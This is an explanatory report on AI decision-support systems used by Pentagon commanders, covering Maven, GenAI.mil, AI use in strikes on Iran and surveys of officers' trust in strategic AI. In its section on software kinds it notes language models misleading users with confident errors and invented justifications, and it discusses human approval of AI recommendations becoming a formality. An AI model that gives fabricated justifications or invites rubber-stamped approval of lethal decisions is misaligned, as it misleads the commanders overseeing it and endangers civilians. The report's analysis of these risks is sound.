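# AI decision support for Pentagon commanders and international concern over its use in strategic decisions

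## What is AI decision support, and what makes a decision strategic?

An AI decision support system is software that uses artificial intelligence to process information and offer assessments or recommendations, which a human may accept or reject. Armed forces use such systems to search satellite images, translate intercepted conversations, rank possible targets and draft plans. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes the Pentagon as moving from experiments to wider operational use, most recently in Iran. "Pentagon" means the US Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War.

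Militaries and businesses have used computerised decision support systems since the 1970s, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of military software. The software can now help with more of a headquarters' work, which raises the question of which decisions it should support. Helping an analyst find a missile launcher is different from advising a president on whether to widen a war.

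### The three levels of war

Military doctrine sorts decisions into three levels. In a regional war, for example, an enemy might fire missiles at US bases from launchers mounted on lorries. An analyst studying an image of a wood makes a tactical decision when she judges whether the shape under the trees is a launcher or a timber lorry, because the decision concerns a single engagement. The headquarters above her makes an operational decision when it plans a week of strikes and chooses which launchers, radars and fuel depots to hit first, because the operational level covers campaigns that link many engagements. The president and a few advisers make a strategic decision when they choose whether to bomb the enemy's capital or to stop and offer terms. Strategic decisions include those on war aims, on ending a war and on escalation (a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, intended or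 not).

*Levels of Failure* (LeFever, 2020) traces the middle level in US doctrine only as far back as the Army's 1982 field manual, which introduced it to link tactical actions to military objectives. LeFever, a Marine Corps major, argues that the model has since come to be used to explain how tactics relate to national policy, and that it does this badly. The borders between levels are certainly blurred. A combatant command is a US headquarters that runs operations in one region or function, such as Central Command for the Middle East. It straddles one of these borders because its commander runs the campaign and also advises the civilians who set its aims.

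Even so, decisions at each level are about different things. The analyst in the example does not need to ask why the launcher should be destroyed, and the campaign planners are looking for a good way to stop the missile fire, because someone above them has already set the aim. A strike on the capital raises the question of what the aim should be, because the next move depends on whether the war is meant to stop the missile fire, topple the government or bring it into negotiations.

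The answer also depends on how people will react. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, separates predictions based on physical laws from predictions about human interactions, for which accurate models and directly observed data are lacking. Predicting how a cornered government will respond is of the second kind, unlike predicting a missile's path.

A decision's level does not depend on the rank of the person who makes it. A four-star general who watches a drone's video feed and tells the crew which lorry to hit is making a tactical choice. A lieutenant who mistakenly reports that a nuclear launcher carries conventional missiles has made a tactical error, but one that could have strategic effects. If the launcher is destroyed, the enemy may think that an attempt to disarm it has begun. A rule keeping AI away from presidents and senior generals would therefore not, by itself, keep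 AI out of the events that start or widen wars.

### How a staff serves its commander

Command is the lawful authority to direct forces and the responsibility for the result. Commanders delegate much of their work but keep that responsibility. Their staff, which may number hundreds of people in a large headquarters, works in a rough sequence.

Intelligence officers use images, intercepts and radar tracks to work out where the launchers are, how they move and what the enemy seems to intend. Planners study what higher headquarters wants and what forces and limits they have to work with, then sketch several possible plans, called courses of action. One might be to hunt the launchers individually, another to cut the roads and fuel they depend on, and a third to attack the headquarters that directs them. Officers test each plan against what the enemy could do in reply, compare the drawbacks and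 risks, and brief the commander, who picks one, combines two or tells the staff to think again. The staff turns the choice into orders. Units act on them, and their reports become the next round of information.

Software can help at nearly every step. Wood and colleagues describe its role using the "OODA loop", US colonel John Boyd's model of decision-making, which is short for observe, orient, decide and act. In their account, decision support mostly serves the first two phases by sifting raw intelligence and assembling a coherent picture. It can then generate, evaluate and rank courses of action, which is part of the third phase. Software can also help write up the orders, since that is mostly work with text.

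CSET says commanders at the operational level are interested in AI decision support because they have to absorb a lot of information quickly and make life-and-death decisions based on it. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, describes another benefit, drawing on the use of language models in operational planning teams, the ad hoc groups that design a particular operation. Its first lesson is that the models' value is most obvious in "divergent" thinking, when the team is widening its range of options, rather than later, when it sorts ideas into coherent categories. In the launcher war, the models might suggest a fourth plan that nobody in the room had proposed.

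Another article in War on the Rocks argues that choosing between demands that cannot all be met is an inherently human function of command, and that algorithms "cannot decide what deserves priority". Suppose the air defences can protect the port or the airfield but not both. Taken literally, the quoted claim is too strong, because a program can rank the port above the airfield once someone has given it weights for each. But choosing the weights is the decision, and if staff treat the ranking as an analytical finding, nobody takes responsibility for that choice. The article also warns that faster planning may take away the time in which commanders exercise judgement.

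### Four kinds of software

"AI decision support" covers tools that have little in common technically. The simplest way to tell them apart is by their inputs and outputs.

| Kind | What goes in | What comes out | In the launcher war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based aid | Facts in a fixed format | Whatever the hand-written rules dictate, such as an alert | A warning whenever radar reports a launch near a base |
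| Machine-learning classifier | Images, sound or other sensor data | A label, usually with a confidence score | "Launcher, 87%" beside a shape under the trees |
| Large language model | Text, such as reports and questions | Text, such as a summary, an answer or a draft plan | Three draft courses of action for the coming week |
| AI agent | A goal, plus access to software tools | The product of a series of steps | A ranked list of launchers with sources and strike options |

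The early systems were rule-based and relied on intricate decision trees, to which developers gradually added more expert knowledge. An engineer can trace which rule produced an alert, but the rules cover only the cases their writers foresaw. Developers later shifted from writing rules to training classifiers on data. A developer shows the program many labelled examples, and it learns patterns that distinguish launchers from lorries. But CSET warns that AI systems are prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data, so a classifier trained on desert images may do poorly in a snowy forest.

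A large language model is an AI model, trained on text, that can summarise, answer questions and draft plans. Its writing is equally fluent whether it is right or wrong, and CSET lists confident errors and invented justifications among the ways such models mislead their users. An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out a series of steps instead of answering one question. It saves the most labour of the four, but it is also the most prone to carrying an early mistake through later work, since each step builds on the one before.

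Real products mix these kinds. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, a data platform from the US company Palantir. Palantir also built the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-enabled platform for fusing intelligence and managing targets. MetaConstellation combines models that recognise objects in images, models that parse text, alerts that follow rules set by the user, and an interface that takes questions in plain English. Much of this description comes from Palantir's own claims, and Wood and colleagues complain that journalists often repeat the company's marketing without scrutiny.

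Narrower tools do one job. Clearview AI matches faces against a database of billions of pictures, many of them from Russian social media. A system from the company Primer translates intercepted Russian speech and summarizes it in bullet points. The two tools make different kinds of errors. Facial recognition may produce false matches, possibly more often for some ethnic groups than for others, while the speech tool may flag a harmless regional expression as suspicious. Wood and colleagues conclude that a criticism of one type of system does not automatically apply to another, and that people who debate "military AI" should name the system they mean.

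### Informing, recommending and deciding

The same program can inform, recommend or decide. It informs when it describes the situation ("there are eleven launchers in this valley") and recommends when it ranks options or proposes an action. It decides when its output takes effect without anyone choosing it, and it is then no longer decision support.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways give a worked example that shows how close these can be. Analysts ask a system to find and prioritise targets. Its agents combine intercepted conversations between enemy commanders, satellite images of concealed vehicles and posts by nearby civilians about unusual military movement. They return a ranked list with confidence levels, sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each target. An analyst selects one target and asks for ways to strike it, and the system pairs aircraft or other platforms with suitable munitions.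 The analyst then learns that the target is about to move and asks for new options that use only what is already in the area. The one available munition has a larger blast radius, so the system provides a new estimate of civilian harm. The commander and a military lawyer weigh the risk of letting the target escape against the added risk to civilians.

People made the decision in that story, but the software produced the list, the options and the estimate of civilian harm. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that such systems shape the range of choices before a human gets involved. Staffs have always done this too, since an officer who briefs three plans has already discarded a fourth, but a commander can ask that officer what he left out and why. A machine's recommendation is harder to verify independently under time pressure, and the system's pace adds to that pressure.

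The best-known AI systems that make recommendations are two Israeli ones, Lavender and Gospel. Lavender gives individuals a risk score based on factors such as calling patterns, social media connections and frequent changes of address, and ranks them as possible targets. Public knowledge of it comes mainly from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. Gospel proposes buildings and infrastructure as targets, and Israel maintains that a human operator must approve any lethal or destructive action. Wood and colleagues regard tools of this type as more fraught than those that only process intelligence, because recommendation tools let people offload the question of who may live or die, but concede that both types can make the same mistake. A timber lorry may be destroyed whether a map labels it as a launcher or a target list ranks it first.

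### Why decision support is not an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. If software flags the launcher and an officer orders an aircraft to attack it, the software was decision support. If the officer sends a munition over the wood to search for launchers and strike what it finds, the munition is an autonomous weapon. The same image classifier could be used in both, which helps explain why people confuse them. Autonomous weapons are not new. Israel's Harpy, which homes in on radars, is an established example.

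The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, sets the Pentagon's rules for such weapons. It applies to weapons that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", and to semi-autonomous ones. The 2012 version used the phrase "human operator". The 2023 version drops "human" but, as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out, defines an operator as a person, so little changes. More important for decision support, the directive's scope section excludes autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". Rosen and Anderson-Samways therefore find that the directive does not cover software that analyses intelligence, generates targets or ranks courses of action.

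These definitions may change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary with concerns about the risk to US troops and allies.

Autonomous weapons and decision support also raise different concerns. For weapons with limited autonomy, Wood and colleagues are mostly concerned about reliability, predictability and mistaken targets. For decision support, they add that it may weaken its users' judgement. The difference is greater at the strategic level, where a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons would not cover a language model that advised a president to bomb a capital.

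### In the loop, on the loop, and how far to trust the advice

An automated process has a human in the loop if a person must approve each action. It has a human on the loop if a person supervises and can intervene, but the process continues if they do nothing. The Pentagon's definition of autonomous weapons, as it appears in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), covers human-on-the-loop systems, since it includes weapons that an operator can override but that need no further input after activation.

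Decision support has attracted less scrutiny than weapons have because, by definition, it has a human in the loop. Rosen and Anderson-Samways call this reasoning flawed, since human approval can be a formality. The value of that approval depends on how people treat advice from machines, which they can trust too much or too little.

Automation bias means following a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. An analyst who has seen the software identify forty launchers correctly may approve the forty-first without opening the image, which shows a timber lorry. Rosen and Anderson-Samways expect the danger to be greatest when a system combines several steps of analysis into a single recommendation and events are moving fast. Algorithm aversion, the opposite error, means rejecting a machine's advice although it is more reliable than one's own judgement. An officer who once saw the classifier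 mistake a lorry for a launcher may go back to identifying launchers himself, although he makes that mistake more often than the classifier does.

Both terms assume that somebody knows how accurate the machine is. A staff can estimate how accurately software identifies launchers by comparing its labels with what is later found under the trees. Nobody can check advice to bomb a capital or offer terms this way, because the war happens only once. If the president offers terms and the fighting stops, no one learns what the bombing would have done. Without a track record, no one can tell whether an adviser who distrusts the software on such a question is showing algorithm aversion or good sense.

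## What has the Pentagon fielded for its commanders?

The Pentagon's main AI platform grew out of Project Maven. In 2017, US drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch, so Deputy Defense Secretary Bob Work set up a small team under Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel. Its first job was to see whether software could pick out the objects that mattered, a task whose results people could check.

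### From drone video to a shared platform

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave a House subcommittee the official history of Maven in *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026). He said that analysts had been spending sixteen-hour days watching drone footage, and that Maven's engineers were right to think models could flag objects for them. But flagging objects was not enough while analysts still had to work across eight disconnected screens and a stack of PowerPoint slides, so the engineers joined the units that would use the software and built tools around how those units made decisions.

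Maven is a Pentagon programme whose work includes image-recognition models. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place. The Maven Smart System is the software platform that displays the models' results, along with much else. News reports often confuse the programme with the platform, but *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes them and is the fullest public account of the platform.

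The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, a headquarters that deploys at short notice, did much to shape the platform through its Scarlet Dragon exercises. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how soldiers and developers worked in 90-day cycles, timed so that they could test whether the latest changes had helped in regular exercises. At least 21 companies took part. When soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed, they could go straight to its developers.

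By 2024, Central Command's version of the Maven Smart System drew on 179 data sources, according to CSIS. Every combatant command now uses the platform, and Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that officials are adding data on supplies, budgets and unit readiness. The war with Iran had shown them that planners needed a better way to check operations against a 90-day picture of munitions stocks. In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg announced that the platform would become a program of record, which gives it a settled place in the defence budget. The 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for the Maven Smart System and a related platform, the Joint Fires Network.

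The number of Maven users has grown quickly, though the counts are rough. CSIS cites a report of more than 20,000 in May 2025. A year later, Stanley told Congress there were over 50,000. In September 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported a Pentagon official's figure of over 100,000. The Marine Corps then opened the platform to all its commands, including the reserves, under a 1 October agreement. Marines already file their situation reports through it (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*), so many users may never work on a target.

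Transportation Command moves troops and cargo for the other commands. Its chief data and AI officer said that specialists built about 33 applications inside Maven during the first two weeks of the Iran war, and that about half remain in use. One summarises the previous day's aircraft and cargo movements in about 15 seconds, a job that used to occupy four or five people for hours. The Vanguard USA reported the claim in *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* and said it had found no independent confirmation.

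### One target, from sensor to damage assessment

CSIS's description of Pentagon demonstrations and Probasco's account of the exercises show how a staff could use the Maven Smart System to deal with the launcher in the earlier example, which was hidden in a wood.

The cycle starts with drone video, satellite images, radar returns and intercepted signals, which arrive in often incompatible formats. The platform places them on one map. Cukor has said that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time getting hold of data and 3 percent analysing it.

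Next, a computer-vision model searches the images and draws a yellow box around anything that resembles a launcher. An analyst then checks the label and should catch mistakes, such as a timber lorry labelled as a launcher.

Before a confirmed launcher becomes a target, staff fix its position, rule out anything they may not lawfully attack, and decide how much it matters compared with everything else they have found. They then nominate it for attack. The platform keeps the list of targets and the intelligence behind it.

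An algorithm then helps pair the target with a weapon by proposing and ranking the forces that could strike it. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. An aircraft ten minutes away might be a better choice than a closer one that is about to run out of fuel.

The request for approval goes up the chain of command on the same system. If the authorized officer approves, the order goes to the unit that will fire. Analysts then study new images to judge the damage and store their assessment on the platform. If a launcher survived, it goes through the cycle again.

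Much of the time saved comes from doing all this in one place, an improvement that owes more to ordinary software integration than to AI. CSIS quotes a March 2026 presentation in which Stanley said staff had previously needed eight or nine systems and moved detections between them by hand.

Language models, which came later, can answer questions, draft courses of action and look for patterns across thousands of detections. An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS repeats these figures without explaining how they were measured. Its account of the individual tools also rests partly on unpublished Palantir documents and a demonstration with an invented scenario, so it is better evidence of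 what the platform offers than of how staffs use it.

### Twenty people against two thousand

The best-known evidence for Maven's value is a comparison of headcounts. Probasco reports that a cell of roughly 20 people in the XVIII Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The 2003 cell had more than 2,000 people and is widely seen as the most efficient in US military history.

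Her team interviewed current and former members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. The team studied how the army had managed to build the software, and left out most details of its performance because the system was in operational use. A reader cannot tell which measure of performance the two cells had in common, or whether the 2,000 people had duties that the 20 did not. The figure of 20 presumably also leaves out the engineers who built and adjusted the software.

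The comparison measures output per person, and the result for the 20-person cell comes from exercises in which units fired live rounds at practice targets. It doesn't measure how often either cell chose the wrong target, how many civilians its choices would have killed, or how 20 people would cope with weeks of real war. CSET, which also published Probasco's study, repeats the figures in the summary of a 2026 paper without mentioning that the 20-person result came from an exercise.

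Army leaders want firing units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about whether to choose or dismiss a target. If 20 people shared that work equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

### The strategy of January 2026

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a new AI strategy on 9 January 2026. In the memo, the Department of War (2026) tells senior leaders and the heads of the combatant commands to build an "AI-first" fighting force and lists seven "Pace-Setting Projects", each under a single accountable leader.

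| Project | Area | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Warfighting | Elite units and technology companies test ways of fighting with AI and against it |
| Agent Network | Warfighting | AI agents for battle management and decision support |
| Ender's Foundry | Warfighting | Faster development and use of AI-enabled simulations |
| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Turning technical intelligence into weapons within hours |
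| Project Grant | Intelligence | Moving deterrence from fixed postures to "dynamic pressure" |
| GenAI.mil | Enterprise | Commercial AI models for three million staff, at all classification levels |
| Enterprise Agents | Enterprise | A method for building AI agents that do office work |

Agent Network is the project that matters most to commanders. Its scope runs "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", so it covers both the operational and the tactical level. The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Hegseth describes the project in one sentence and does not specify which actions an agent may take alone and which need a person's approval.

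Project Grant comes closest to strategy because it concerns deterrence, or persuading an opponent not to act. The memo promises "interpretable results" but does not explain what the software will produce. In his testimony four months later, Stanley said that Grant and Open Arsenal break down barriers between military and intelligence data. He also said that Indo-Pacific Command, the headquarters responsible for any war with China, co-leads both Grant and Agent Network.

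Hegseth wanted first demonstrations within six months and the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release. A "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement that does not come from statute, and exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review. The memo says the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment here means AI that does not quite do what its users intend. The memo calls for measuring deployment speed, usage and mission impact, but not how often a system's advice turns out to be right.

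Little is publicly known about the results so far. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, wrote in August that the department had missed its July deadline for the demonstrations and had made no statement about the projects' status. The claim about status is too sweeping, since officials regularly announce user numbers for GenAI.mil and Stanley had said in May that all seven projects were under way. He reported no results for Agent Network or Project Grant, but he mentioned related work, including a tool for supply decisions at Indo-Pacific Command and a joint effort with European Command to bring AI agents into its headquarters.

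### GenAI.mil and Thunderforge

GenAI.mil reaches many more people than Maven and is used mostly for more routine work. Hegseth launched it in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini that staff could use for sensitive but unclassified information, Joint Base San Antonio reported. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok became available on it in August 2026.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, gave the often-repeated figure of 1.5 million users in June, comparing it with 80,000 AI users the previous December (DefenseScoop, 2026). In September, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026) quoted another official, James Mazol, as saying that 1.7 million of the department's three million personnel had used GenAI.mil, about half a million of them nearly every day. Within days, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one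 week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher number. More people cannot have used the site in one week than had ever used it, so the officials were probably counting different things. Mazol's figure of half a million is the most informative, because the totals include people who tried the site once.

Staff can also build their own agents on GenAI.mil. Stanley said over 60,000 had been deployed by May, and that some give guidance on the law of armed conflict. Mazol said the department would extend the most advanced models to its secret and top-secret networks, which would bring them closer to the people who write war plans.

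Thunderforge is a system that military planners would use to draft campaigns and test them in simulations and wargames. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to commercial technology firms, awarded Scale AI a prototype contract for it in March 2025. The design combines Scale's AI agents with a Microsoft language model and with Lattice, a program from the arms company Anduril that merges sensor data. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that Indo-Pacific Command and European Command would receive it first.

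The unit listed its uses as "campaign development, theater-wide resource allocation, and strategic assessment" in a statement quoted by Defense One (2025). The first two belong to the operational level. "Strategic assessment" could mean an estimate of Beijing's intentions or a routine review of a campaign's progress.

Thunderforge's current status is unclear. Neither Hegseth's memo nor Stanley's testimony mentions it, although the testimony describes agent projects at the same two commands. The work may have continued under another name or stopped at the prototype stage.

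### The war against Iran

Officials have confirmed that US forces used AI tools in Operation Epic Fury, the strikes on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that the tools could turn processes that had taken hours or days "into seconds", and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. In May Stanley told Congress that Maven and a companion data platform had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets.

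Stanley gave the period as 38 days in a speech that Breaking Defense covered in *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. A Pentagon spokesperson told the same outlet that peak daily use of Maven's generative AI had risen about 45-fold and had reached about 20 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process, on one day. The Pentagon declined to give examples of what staffs had used it for. The official figures therefore indicate heavy use of the platform but don't measure how much any decision depended on it.

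Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran operations and Cooper's description of the attack as nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. CSIS calls the same 1,000 a tenfold increase on what was possible before the Maven Smart System, but does not name its baseline. The two claims are hard to reconcile, because if Cooper was comparing numbers of targets, the military managed about 500 in a day in 2003 without Maven.

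The pace also fell after the first day. Defense officials cite just over 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours, which leaves about 1,000 for the next three days. That daily rate is close to the average for the whole campaign, about 340. Planners normally prepare a long target list before a war begins, so the first day's total is a poor guide to how many targets a staff with AI can find and approve from scratch.

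Accounts differ on what the software did with those first 1,000 targets. CSIS writes that the military used Maven to help strike them. Kane and Chaudhry, citing the Washington Post, write that Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's language model, through Maven to "generate and prioritize" them. Only the second account describes a language model proposing whom or what to attack. The Pentagon did not respond to journalists' questions about Maven's role, and Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment, according to Oninvest's *Anthropic's AI played a key role in U.S. strikes on Iran*.

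*Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios", hours after President Trump, in a dispute with Anthropic, had ordered federal agencies to stop using it. Claude was probably running inside Maven. CSIS found that Anthropic's models had powered the platform's language tools until then, and quotes Michael's complaint that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor". It is much less certain what Claude contributed to any particular strike.

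Grok has since received some of the credit. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes* cites a sworn statement by Stanley in a lawsuit over pollution from xAI's data centres. The statement is hard to reconcile with Michael's remark about a single vendor. It was also part of an effort to block the lawsuit, so the Pentagon had a reason to stress how much it needed Grok.

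None of these numbers measures accuracy. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* lists more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets as part of the total. The White House claimed that every target was a legitimate military target, while the New York Times and others reported that civilian buildings were destroyed. A count of targets struck also does not identify errors such as the first-day strike that killed at least 175 people at a school in Minab, reportedly because of outdated intelligence.

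### Which level each system serves

Most of the AI decision support the Pentagon is known to have fielded is for tactical and operational decisions. Claims about what it has fielded are harder to check the closer the systems come to strategic decisions.

| System | Level | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Maven: detection and weapon pairing | Tactical | Demonstrations, exercises and official statements about Iran |
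| Maven: planning and coordinating strikes | Operational | Official claims that weeks of work now take hours |
| Transportation Command's applications | Operational | One official's account |
| GenAI.mil | Mostly office work, at any level | User counts, which conflict |
| Agent Network | Tactical and operational | Stated aim, no published results |
| Thunderforge | Operational, perhaps strategic | Prototype contract of 2025, status unclear |
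| Project Grant | Strategic | Stated aim, no published results |

The most direct evidence of AI near strategic decisions is Stanley's testimony that Maven provides a "single-pane-of-glass" for everyone from the deployed operator to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the President. If he is right, the people who decide whether a war continues may be viewing it through a picture assembled by software. A map of destroyed launchers informs a president and doesn't recommend a decision, but it may make the part of the war that sensors can detect look like the most important part. The Marine Corps' message on the new licences, relayed in The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*, similarly refers to "strategic, operational, and tactical data". That phrase also describes what goes into the system and does not specify who asks it for advice.

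Political material also reaches commanders through more routine tools. One application at Transportation Command collected State Department cables and summarised those likely to affect the command's work, such as messages about bases and overflight rights. The software did not give strategic advice, but it determined which diplomatic news busy officers saw. It could have wrongly left out a cable showing that an ally was losing patience with the war.

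No official statement about Epic Fury describes anyone using a model for advice on whether to start the war, widen it or offer terms. The "battle scenarios" in the Wall Street Journal's report might have included Iran's possible retaliation, or only flight paths and fuel. The Pentagon would not give examples even of how its staffs used Maven to plan strikes, so its silence about strategic uses is weak evidence that there were none.

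## Who trusts AI with strategic judgement?

A common view is that officers and the public accept military AI near the battlefield but distrust it in strategy. This is plausible but hard to test, because strategic uses tend to differ from tactical ones in several ways at once. Someone who would let software look for missile launchers, but not choose whether to bomb a capital, may think strategy is the wrong job for a machine. She may also dislike the loss of a human check, or fear how many people the decision could kill. To isolate the objection to AI in strategy, a researcher has to change the level of the decision while keeping the human's role and the use of force the same.

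### Machines in charge of battles and of wars

Paul Lushenko, an Army officer who teaches at the US Army War College, is one of the few researchers who have varied the level of decision-making. In October 2023 he surveyed officers there and at the Naval War College. Most were majors, lieutenant colonels, colonels or their naval equivalents, the ranks from which the services will choose their next generals and admirals.

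For *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, Lushenko (2023) randomly assigned the officers to five groups. Four groups each read about an AI-enhanced technology used for either tactical or strategic decisions, with either human or machine oversight. The fifth group, the baseline, read a scenario that specified neither the type of decision nor the type of oversight. The officers then rated their trust in the technology and their support for it, each on a scale from one to five. Trust here means a belief that the technology will reliably perform as expected.

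Lushenko labels the four combinations with terms from the military literature, some taken from Greek myth. A centaur, with a human head on a horse's body, stands for a person directing machines. A minotaur, with a bull's head on a man's body, stands for a machine directing people.

| Decisions | Oversight | Label | Trust against baseline | Support against baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical | Human | Centaur | Chart only | Chart only |
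| Tactical | Machine | Minotaur | Chart only | Changed by about 6.5%, the most favourable of the four |
| Strategic | Human | Mosaic | Down 10.5% | Chart only |
| Strategic | Machine | Singleton, or "AI-general" | Down 18.8% | Down 18.3% |

The mosaic group is the closest to AI decision support. Lushenko's examples include software that forecasts an enemy's moves, helps find a workable strategy or plans supplies while people stay in charge. His tests gave different results on whether officers distrusted this kind of help. When he compared average ratings with the baseline, the drops for both strategic groups were statistically significant, meaning they were unlikely to be due to chance alone. When he estimated the change in the probability that an officer would trust the technology, only the drop for machine-run strategy was significant.

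Neither drop shows that officers trust strategic AI less than tactical AI. The baseline scenario did not specify a strategic or tactical use, so officers who read it may have pictured anything from a drone to a translation program. Showing a difference would require comparing the strategic and tactical groups, but Lushenko gives no figure for tactical trust in his text and describes no test between the two. His figures are more informative about oversight. Among officers who read about strategic uses, trust fell about eight points further when a machine was in charge, although he reports no direct test of that gap either.

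Lushenko's results for support come closer to isolating the effect of decision level, because the minotaur and singleton groups both read about machine oversight and differed only in the level of the decisions. Support for machine-run strategy fell by 18.3%, while support for machine-run tactics changed by about 6.5%, though Lushenko doesn't specify whether it rose or fell. The two groups were about 25 points apart if it rose and about 12 points apart if it fell. Either way, officers were more willing to support machine-run tactics than machine-run strategy. Lushenko sums up their attitude by citing the strategist Kenneth Payne, who expects "warbots" to make incredible combatants but limited strategists.

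These percentages may not be reliable. The officers were a convenience sample, and Lushenko's article does not give their number. Another survey he ran at the same two colleges in the same month drew nearly 100 usable responses. If this one was of similar size, each group had about 20 members, and one officer switching from the highest rating to the lowest would have lowered the group's average by about 0.2 points on the five-point scale.

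### Supporting what one does not trust

The officers preferred machine-run tactics to tactical AI under human oversight, which is evidence that soldiers do not always want a human in control. Yet they supported machine-run tactics significantly more than they trusted them. Lushenko calls this a "trust paradox" and suggests that officers feel obliged to embrace a form of warfare that goes against their own preferences. Senior leaders have told them that the side that strikes targets soonest after detecting them will win the next war, and putting a machine in charge should shorten that time.

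Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke returned to the point in *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, an Army War College podcast. Lushenko said senior officers have been "enculturated to support capabilities they don't trust", because the military's leadership describes AI as a game-changer. That may be right, but there is also a less troubling explanation. An officer can expect a weapon to fail fairly often and still want it if she thinks fighting without it would be worse.

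Two other patterns in the survey fit this explanation. Officers who thought the United States had to adopt AI because other countries were doing so tended to trust it more, as did those who saw a moral obligation to use it abroad. More educated officers trusted it less. Lushenko did not assign these beliefs or degrees at random, so he cannot show that they caused the differences in trust.

He also asks whether officers might support giving some authority over nuclear weapons to tactical AI that they do not trust. He concedes that the idea may seem outlandish and calls for more testing. Officers' ratings of an unspecified battlefield technology are weak evidence of their views on nuclear release, and those who accept a machine giving orders to a patrol may well oppose giving it authority over nuclear weapons.

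### A war room without a strategic decision

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026) presents Lushenko's other survey from October 2023 as evidence on AI in "strategic-level decision-making". The paper appeared in a journal's special issue on AI and the decision to go to war. The survey is a conjoint experiment, a method market researchers use to learn which product features matter most. Respondents rate a series of invented products whose features vary at random, and the researcher works out how much each feature affects the ratings.

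Each officer rated nine versions of a military AI technology. Lushenko varied nine features:

- whether it worked on the ground, in the air or in space
- its purpose, such as strikes or intelligence collection
- its precision
- its autonomy
- the number of civilian casualties
- the number of friendly troops it saved
- its contribution to the mission
- who regulated it
- which other country had adopted it

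He converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust). Average trust was 0.70 for technology with maximum precision and 0.59 for technology with moderate precision. The estimates below show that difference alongside those for other features.

| Change in the technology | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| Most civilian casualties instead of fewest | −0.31 |
| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +0.11 |
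| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Full autonomy instead of shared control | −0.09 |
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 |

Civilian casualties affected officers' ratings far more than anything else. Officers rated a system lower once it killed more than about 20 civilians, however much it contributed to the mission. One wrote that he would accept civilian deaths if the system saved at least as many American soldiers. Neither the physical setting nor which other country used the technology made a clear difference, although some officers wrote that they felt less confident when adversaries used it. One pointed out that if China had adopted the technology, it might also have developed counters to it.

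Lushenko stresses international regulation, and the officers trusted AI more with it than with no regulation. But average trust was 0.67 under international regulation and 0.66 under US regulation, which is not a statistically significant difference. The officers seem to have wanted AI to be regulated but not to have cared much who regulated it. Those who endorsed congressional approval of military AI also trusted it more, though the evidence for that link is weaker.

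The problem is that the officers appear to have been rating battlefield equipment rather than strategic advice. Lushenko asked them to imagine a large war in which US Army forces adopt a new AI-enabled technology against a peer adversary. He did not tell them that it advised a president, drafted war aims or weighed an offer of terms. Several features, such as whether it flies and how many soldiers it saves, only make sense for equipment in the field. The officers' comments also fit this reading. One wanted accuracy above 95 percent in "strike systems without a human to hold accountable", which is sensible for a drone but has no obvious meaning for advice on ending a war.

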